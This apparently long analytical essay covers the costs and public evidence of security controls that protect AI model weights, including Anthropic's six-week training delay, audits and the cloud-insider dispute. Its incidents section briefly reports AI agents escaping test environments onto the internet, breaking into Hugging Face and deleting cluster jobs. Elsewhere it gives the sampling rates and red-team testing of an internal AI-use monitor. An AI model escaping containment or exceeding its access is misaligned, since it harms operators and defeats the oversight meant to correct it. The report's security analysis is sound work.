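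Equipping new employees is cheap. If the imagined company doubled in size, keys for the 5,000 new employees would cost $0.6 million, background checks $1 million and device software $1.5 million. But several controls rely on familiarity with the employee, so they work less well for newcomers. When a help desk asks a manager to recognise an employee on video, the check is weaker if the two met only three weeks ago. Software that flags unusual behaviour has no record of a new employee's usual behaviour.

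The security team also has to grow, and its new hires need time to learn. Suppose a new hire does three-quarters of an experienced person's work in the first year. To double the capacity of a team of 142, including the insider programme's staff, the company would have to hire 189 people instead of 142. The extra 47 would add about $24 million to that year's costs.

Money may not be enough to hire the security staff a leading AI developer needs. Nearly all the security chiefs in a survey by IANS and Artico Search said their teams were short of staff, and that this had led them to delay or cancel security projects. *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025) says average growth in security budgets had halved from 8% to 4%. A leading AI developer has the money to outbid those companies for people with ordinary skills, but very few people anywhere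 have already secured terabyte-sized weights across several data centres.

Running the model in more places also takes more work. Each cloud provider has its own way of writing permissions and its own logs, so a rule engineers have tested at one may behave differently at another. If ten of the 25 people in the network and cloud row look after one provider, three more providers would add 30 people and $15 million a year.

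A developer that runs its own data centres takes on security work that a cloud company would otherwise do. In October 2026 Anthropic added a goal for platform security because more of its software was going to run directly on the machines, without a cloud company's layer underneath. The developer also needs guards for its sites. At an assumed $80,000 a person, one guard post staffed day and night costs about $380,000 a year, and a site with four posts costs about $1.5 million.

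Growing companies also accumulate old permissions, which take staff time to review. If each of 5,000 employees has 40 permissions and managers spend ten seconds reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take about 2,200 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time employee works. But in ten seconds a manager can only click "keep", not find out whether anyone still uses the permission. Making permissions expire automatically takes less staff time and probably works better.

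### Time that staff lose

Security controls also take up the time of everyone else at the company. If all 5,000 employees cost $500,000 a year each, five minutes a day of their time is worth $26 million a year, and sixteen minutes a day is worth about as much as the entire security budget. This lost time doesn't appear in the accounts, so it is easy to overlook when choosing controls.

The amount of delay depends far more on how broadly a company applies a control than on which control it chooses. The next table compares a narrow and a broad version of three common sources of delay. All the rates are invented. Each extra login takes 15 seconds plus a minute to get back to work, and people who need hourly logins make seven extra ones a day. People who need approval make two requests a week, and each request takes half an hour of waiting and five minutes of a colleague's time. Each of 2,000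 engineers has one program blocked a month.

| Source of delay | Narrow version | Cost a year | Broad version | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly logins | 100 people with privileged accounts | $0.9 million | All 5,000 staff | $46 million |
| Waiting for a second approver | 25 people with access to the weights | $0.4 million | 500 people | $7.3 million |
| Blocked software | Answer within five minutes | $0.5 million | Answer within an hour | $6.5 million |

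The narrow versions cost about $2 million in total and the broad ones almost $60 million. Giving fewer people access to the weights therefore saves time as well as making theft harder, provided that the other researchers can work through the restricted interfaces. Building those interfaces is expensive, and the budget above covers it only through the 25 people who look after networks and the weight store.

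Waiting costs more when it leaves machines idle. Half an hour of an engineer's time is worth $136, but if she is waiting for permission to restart a job on 10,000 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each, the delay also wastes $10,000 of computing. Avoiding just a few such delays can justify paying an approver to be on call at night.

Lost time also weakens security, because staff look for ways around the controls that slow them down. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that people will put up with only so much effort for their employer's benefit, and work around the rules once they reach that limit. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure the limit, but a later study by Sasse and colleagues, *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (2014), found the same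 pattern among 23 US government employees who recorded every login for a day. Repeated logins interrupted their work, and they had developed workarounds and habits to avoid them.

If that is right, requiring everyone to log in hourly would not be worthwhile even if the lost time cost the company nothing. It would make staff less willing to put up with the second approver and the ban on copying weights to a convenient server, which the company needs them to accept. Engineers are the staff most able to get around a rule, and they are also the ones with access.

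The cost of compartmented research, in which each group learns only what its own project needs, is the hardest of these to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels of protection for research know-how to be mostly an extension of ordinary company practice. The third level adds formal compartments, and the two highest would restrict remote work, travel and communication. A 5% slowdown for 200 researchers would cost $5 million a year in pay. The larger loss would be ideas that nobody had because two people never discussed their work, and no study has estimated that loss. A developer that wants to protect only its weights can avoid much of this, since researchers can discuss a method freely without being able to copy the weights.

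Anthropic built its prototype of isolated working mainly to measure lost productivity. It has since begun using some of the project's controls, but has not published a figure for the loss. Even a rough percentage would help other developers and would be of very little use to a thief. This kind of isolation belongs to the levels above SL3, so the baseline should reduce productivity less.

### Controls that save time

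Some controls pay for themselves. Google reported in 2023 that its users took an average of 14.9 seconds to log in with a passkey and 30.4 seconds with a password. If 5,000 employees each log in four times a day, saving 15.5 seconds per login is worth about $5.4 million a year, nine times the price of the hardware keys. The real gain is smaller, because Google measured personal accounts and people can do little useful work in a spare 15 seconds. But passkeys still save time, and staff who now also have to type a code from their phone would save more.

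Switching to workload identity federation, which replaces stored keys with short-lived tokens, eliminates the work of changing keys by hand. If engineers change 5,000 keys every 90 days and each change takes 15 minutes, the switch saves about 5,000 hours a year, worth $1.4 million. The switch itself may take a year or more of engineering.

Dropping each employee's yearly hour of phishing lessons would free another 5,000 hours. The San Diego trial gives little reason to think the company would be less safe without them. Customers' contracts may require the lessons, but the company can still keep them short and use them to teach employees how to report phishing.

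### The six-week delay

The largest sacrifice any developer has publicly made for security is a delay in training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation than it had reached. No incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, which was mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment.

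Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay, including smaller-scale research that would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on model capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. If half of the 100 went to security, they would equal about a third of the imagined company's security staff. The delay could extend past January if Anthropic isn't satisfied by then.

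Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the delay as a pause in releasing a finished model, but that was a separate decision. For reasons unrelated to weight theft, Anthropic had also held back the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own staff's use of one model during further tests.

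How much the delay matters depends on what one measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he calls six weeks very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, measured the delay by when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's median estimate as only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

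Both views can be correct, because a company can lose six weeks against its competitors while the research that leads to later models continues throughout and hardly slows. The same forecasters expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's steps, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on AI capabilities. They expected full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later if the company kept to that wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development.

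Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit for the lost revenue. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter. If all growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed at that pace, revenue would afterwards be about 16% lower than it would have been, a loss of $2.7 billion on quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. The true loss is surely much lower, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and improving them. But even a tenth of the upper limit, lost in a single quarter, would be more than three times the yearly budget above.

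One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of training and have other uses for its computers until January. Outsiders can't rule this out. There is some reason to believe the announcement, though, because Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when it was made, and misleading investors about its plans would carry legal risks.

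Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections when it decided to wait, and it wanted time to go beyond that standard, so the six-week delay should not be counted in the cost of the baseline controls. The delay was also for alignment work, and Anthropic has not said how much of the time security and alignment each needed. A developer that lacks the basic controls could face a similar delay if it discovers the gaps just before a training run. Building the controls earlier costs tens of millions of dollars a year and needn't delay training.

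### What a breach would cost

Coinbase recorded $307 million in expenses in one quarter after criminals bribed its support agents, enough to pay for almost four years of the imagined company's security. That is one of the worst cases on record, though. The criminals who robbed Snowflake's customers caused losses of just over $9.5 million across many companies.

Suppose the controls cost *C* a year and prevent a share *r* of weight thefts, each of which would cost the company *L*. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a theft without them is higher than *C*/(*rL*). The table uses $81.5 million for *C* and one half for *r*, the cautious estimate for commodity attackers from the studies of combined controls.

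| Loss from one theft | Yearly chance at which the controls pay for themselves |
|---|---|
| $200 million, the cost of training Gemini Ultra | 81% |
| $680 million, about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its present rate | 24% |
| $2 billion | 8% |
| $10 billion | 1.6% |

The cost of training one older model doesn't justify the security budget. The case for spending the money rests on larger losses, such as customers who leave or a rival that sells a copy, and on the other break-ins that the same controls prevent. Nobody has good figures for how large the losses would be or how likely they are. Developers may not be able to rely on insurance. Franzen reports that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's share sale, warns investors of security failures and liabilities that insurance might not cover.

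A company's own losses also understate the damage from a stolen model. Someone who runs the model without safeguards may harm people who have never dealt with the developer, and the developer will not bear most of that harm. A developer that considers only its shareholders will therefore spend too little on security. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of its shareholders.

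A leading developer can easily pay for these controls. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale in November 2026, about a thousand times the yearly budget above. Experienced staff are much harder to get and take months to become useful, so a developer has to start hiring well before it trains the model they will protect.

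## How AI developers' practice compares with the bar

A leading developer can afford the baseline controls, but outsiders see only part of what each company has built. Anthropic has published a detailed list of its controls, while most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's security comes from incidents. Any comparison therefore reflects how much each company discloses as well as how secure it is.

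### Four grades of evidence

Public evidence about a developer's security comes in four grades:

- *A promise* states what a company will do, sometimes only once its models become more dangerous.
- *A description* is the company's own account of a control it already has.
- *An outside test* is the finding of an auditor or a hired attacker who examined the control.
- *An incident* shows what happened when something went wrong.

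Promises are the weakest evidence because a company may not keep them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its safety framework to share its evaluation results. A company's description of its practices can be accurate and still leave out exceptions. An incident is hard to dismiss, but it usually exposes only one fault, and a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will seem to have more incidents.

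Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test Anthropic's models before release, but they mostly measure what a model can do rather than how hard it would be to steal.

### What a certificate leaves untested

When customers ask about security, companies often point to certificates, the best known of which are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm examines a sample of records to see whether the controls a company described worked over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for identifying security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them.

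Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had tried to align its programme broadly with both, and with ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI. Its *Transparency Hub* says the company has achieved ISO 42001 and hires independent assessors to evaluate its security.

In such audits, someone outside the company compares its stated processes with its records. But the company chooses which systems the audit covers, so a certificate for its public service may leave out the research cluster. The auditor doesn't usually try to break in. Neither standard limits how fast data may leave a weight store, so a company could pass with a limit too high to stop an attacker from copying the weights.

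Sampling also misses rare exceptions. If 1% of a year's requests for access to the weights bypassed the second approver, an auditor who samples 25 of the year's requests has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of finding no bypass.

A test in which someone tries to defeat the control is much more informative, but few developers publish the results of such tests. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is.

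Anthropic's latest account of how it secures its model weights has had less outside scrutiny. According to thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not.

### Legal duties and voluntary audits

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

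A million dollars is little compared with the $81.5 million a year that the imagined company in the last section would spend on security. The rule may also encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a developer exceeded a published speed limit for outgoing data than that it failed to provide "appropriate" security.

Anthropic uses its December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in that policy might therefore carry no fine.

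SB 53 also does little to make thefts public. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's security commitment requires a company to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, and to put suitable protections in place. This is close to the bar used here. The Code lets each company decide how capable an insider it must stop, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders doesn't obviously breach the Code.

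Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter that contains the security commitment. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

A published framework is weak evidence that a company has thought hard about security, because a developer can adapt one from a free template. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample based mainly on the same chapter of the Code, provides example wording and blank sections for a developer to complete.

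Outside auditors may soon provide better evidence. Reuters reported that six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start without a common standard. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the auditors can examine the systems that hold the weights and publish what they find.

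### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic listed ten "notable" security controls in its February 2026 Risk Report and the same ten in August. How well each control works depends on details that an outsider would need in order to judge it.

| Control | What it does | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down data leaving sensitive systems | The speed of the cap, for each machine and in total |
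| Two-party approval | Makes a second employee approve access to the weights | How many people can approve, and how many false requests they catch |
| Software allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on staff devices | What engineers can run without approval |
| Hardware keys | Make login fail on a fake page | How staff who lose their keys get back in |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved, company-managed devices | Whether the check covers every request or only the login |
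| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights outside the secure area | Who can change the rule |
| Hourly login | Limits sessions for privileged cloud accounts | Whether one session can create longer-lasting access |
| Network segmentation | Separates sensitive systems from the rest | How many permitted routes lead to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | How much activity the logs cover |
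| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | How broad the approved list is |

Anthropic has good reason to keep some of these details from thieves. In February it marked a redaction on only one of the ten controls, two-party approval. By August it had redacted caveats on six. The increase could mean Anthropic found more weaknesses, or only that it became more careful about describing them.

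These redactions may not keep the details from an intruder who has already taken over an employee's account. Anthropic also redacts its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its plans for improving security, but shares the unredacted version with every full-time employee. If the Risk Report's caveats circulate as widely, the intruder could read about the remaining weaknesses before trying to reach the weights.

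Coverage is the one detail outsiders can partly check, at least for Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor examines 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal requests in which a model uses tools. If the monitor picks requests at random, there is an 18% chance that it examines any request in an episode of 100 from the second group (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

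### What ASL-3 promises

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, ASL-3 protections were meant to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised crime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives three exclusions:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
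- about ten other groups with a state's resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights

Apart from insiders, this is close to RAND's OC3. But if AI makes zero-days cheap to find, the second exclusion will be out of date, because ordinary criminal gangs, which Anthropic has promised to stop, could use them too.

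Anthropic has also become more cautious about promising results. It has dropped the fixed lists of required controls in its earlier policies, which it now considers "overly rigid". In its roadmap, it commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are today. It hopes and expects that they will keep out most attackers, but says it can't guarantee how well they will work against future ones. This is more honest than a guarantee nobody could keep, but it gives outsiders less to check.

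According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that stealing its models' weights becomes relatively more attractive to attackers as the company makes it harder to obtain the models' abilities in other ways, such as by training a rival model on Claude's answers.

### The dispute over cloud providers

Copies of Claude's weights run in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's data centres. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where the argument took place. It has four steps:

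1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. The companies that run the data centres have physical access to machines that are using the weights.
3. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of these companies could probably extract the weights without a new software flaw.
4. Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against some of the attackers on its list.

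Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception. He later pointed out that the May 2025 policy excludes sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access to the weights, including people at partner companies. He also doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

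The policy's wording favours Habryka. Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers it meant to stop, and most readers would take an insider to be an employee. It defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", which could describe many data-centre staff who are not permitted to see the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he did not know why the definition was worded that way and said he would push for a clearer version. The February 2026 Risk Report repeats the phrase without specifying whether a provider's staff count as insiders.

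The definition could greatly change how many people are excluded. Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that Anthropic's reading would extend it to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. If each excluded person had an independent 0.1% chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 10% with 100 people and about 92% with 2,500. Most of those attempts might fail, but Anthropic's commitment would not cover any of them.

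On Karnofsky's narrower reading, only people with authorised access are insiders. A technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to read the weights is then an outsider, and Anthropic has promised to stop that technician. Whether Anthropic can do so depends on the provider's hardware.

Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff have no way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design. But the design mainly addresses access through software. Someone who can open a machine and attach equipment has other ways to try to read the data, especially if the hardware doesn't encrypt GPU memory, as Jain and colleagues wrote.

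A developer concerned about criminals has less reason to worry about theft ordered by an executive than about a criminal bribing a technician. Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt at such theft worth the risk within the following year. Bribery is more plausible, given what happened at Coinbase. Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by stating whether its promise covers a bribed technician and publishing the result of an outside test.

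### What the ratings measure

Two recent ratings compare developers, but neither measures how hard it would be to steal a model. The newer one, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Expert reviewers graded nine companies from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

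eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the grades combine 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None of the six is information security, though some indicators may touch on it. The grades rest on public data and on what the companies told the institute, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A company could therefore fail the index and still guard its weights well, or the reverse.

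In a more relevant study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median across all 12 was 18%.

The companies' security scores differ greatly from their overall scores. Amazon came first for describing its security measures, at 74%, although it scored only 18% overall. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40% on this criterion, and Meta scored 10%. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

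The study also scored how clearly each company states the level of protection its models need. Meta and Google DeepMind scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 10%. Meta had stated how strong its protection should be but said little about how it would achieve it. OpenAI had said more about its measures but little about how strong they needed to be. Readers need both to judge whether the measures are adequate.

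Evidence that the measures work was scarce everywhere. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders check their protections, and each scored 25% for it.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments rather than their practice, and they warn that a company with strong but undocumented controls would score poorly. They also helped one of the 12 companies, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. The scores are also becoming outdated, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they examined, and other companies may have revised theirs too.

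### Incidents and who noticed them

An incident can show how quickly a company learns that something is wrong, which affects how much an egress limit helps.

| Incident in 2026 | Time before the company acted | What alerted it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors used Claude models without permission | Several weeks | A tip from outside Anthropic |
| Claude models reached real systems from a partner's test environment | About three months for the earliest case | A review prompted by a similar failure at OpenAI |
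| Unlogged AI agents deleted jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster | Not public | The jobs had disappeared |
| OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 days after they first got out | Suspicious activity, after staff had dismissed an earlier warning |

The three-month figure comes from a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. According to thezvi, Anthropic had missed 141,006 occasions in those tests when its models had unintended internet access.

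In all three Anthropic cases, something other than routine security monitoring raised the alarm. Monitoring may have caught other intrusions that went unreported, because a company has little reason to publicise one that its software stopped within minutes. None of the three cases involved the systems that store the weights, which Anthropic probably watches more closely. Still, the cases are a reason to doubt high guesses for the daily chance of noticing a theft.

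Two other incidents involved information about models, not the models themselves. In March 2026, a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system let anyone who knew where to look read unpublished draft posts, including one about the model the company later announced as Claude Mythos Preview. Website drafts rarely get the protection that weights do, so the mistake is poor evidence of how secure Anthropic's weights are.

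The older case is more serious. In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's latest technology from staff discussions. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or the police, because executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

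The baseline controls should stop an individual like the one who broke into OpenAI. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year later, and only from a newspaper. A developer with no known incidents may therefore have had some it chose not to disclose. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report this one, since the intruder took no weights and nobody was hurt.

### The developers compared

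The next table summarizes the evidence for each control. "Described" means the developer has given its own account of the control, and "promised" means it has only committed to it. "Incident" means the control failed or was missing somewhere in the company, not that the weights were in danger. A dash means the works discussed here don't establish whether the developer has the control. The developer may have it, and may have described it elsewhere.

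| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Described | Incident | – | – | – | – |
| Sessions | Described | – | – | – | – | – |
| Machine credentials | Partly described | Incident | – | – | – | – |
| Vendors | Described; incident | Incident | – | – | – | – |
| Weight access | Described | Promised in 2025 | Promised in 2025 | Promised in 2025 | – | – |
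| Egress | Described; incident in a test environment | Incident in a test environment | – | – | – | – |
| Insiders | Described; monitoring of AI use tested | – | – | – | – | – |

In OpenAI's login incident, Hacktron used a sign-on error to enter employees' accounts. OpenAI's machine credentials leaked when malware reached two employees' computers in May 2026, and its vendor incidents include the 2025 Mixpanel breach. Anthropic's vendor incident was the contractors' use of Mythos Preview. This comparison excludes the thefts of Claude sessions because they affected customers, not Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's rules on where network connections can come from should prevent attackers from using a stolen machine credential on their own computers, but none of its ten controls covers how it stores or replaces these credentials.

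Only one of the 42 cells records an outside test with a public result. That test covered the monitoring of AI use, which is one part of a defence against insiders. Hacktron's intrusion also tested OpenAI's security in a sense, although OpenAI had not requested it.

The table shows that in 2026 attackers or researchers got past several of the controls that a developer at this bar needs. It doesn't show that OpenAI is less secure than Anthropic. OpenAI's incidents are public because it disclosed them or researchers published them, and it fixed the known faults. It may also have controls as good as Anthropic's that it hasn't described.

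The four mostly empty columns call for even more caution, because a developer may have a control without disclosing it. If half of the developers with a good egress limit say nothing about it, and all of those without one also say nothing, then silence only doubles the odds that a developer lacks one. Some security teams stay silent as a matter of policy, which weakens the inference further.

Google is the clearest example of a developer whose security is probably stronger than it has publicly disclosed. Its researchers published much of the evidence for hardware keys and designed the technology that ties browser sessions to one computer. It also runs its own cloud, so fewer outside companies need to hold its weights. Google probably uses its own inventions to protect Google DeepMind's weights, but none of this proves that they are well protected.

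When Stelling and colleagues did their study, Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither joined the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 nor published a safety framework. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had joined the commitments but had not yet published a framework. All three Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, as Meta has done. Attackers don't need to steal those weights, so the bar matters only for models that the companies keep private or have not yet released.

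### Estimates on RAND's scale

No outsider seems to have inspected a leading developer and published the RAND security level it has reached. The available estimates are based on general knowledge of the industry or on the companies' own descriptions of their security.

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, put its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026, with SL3 as its next goal. The forecasters based this on the typical security of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff, not on an inspection. The estimate is now more than a year and a half old.

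A company that cites one of RAND's security levels has not necessarily reached it. Google DeepMind cites the levels in its framework as targets for protecting models with certain dangerous abilities, as Stelling and colleagues describe. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry in the current version of its policy, including protection against a company's own chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks, which puts Anthropic below SL4 by its own account.

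Anthropic's ten controls appear to place it somewhere between RAND's SL2 and SL3. They include hardware keys and outside reviews, which RAND requires at SL2, and two-party approval, which it requires at SL3. SL3 also requires narrow interfaces to the weights, which Anthropic doesn't list, and a programme against insider threats, while ASL-3 doesn't cover many insiders. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, and the redacted caveats could lower it. There isn't enough public evidence to place the other developers.

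Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to improve its security, so it evidently doesn't consider its present security sufficient for long. In its roadmap, the company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also writes that security depends on the weakest link, and a criminal could still exploit any weakness left by the improvements it doesn't finish.
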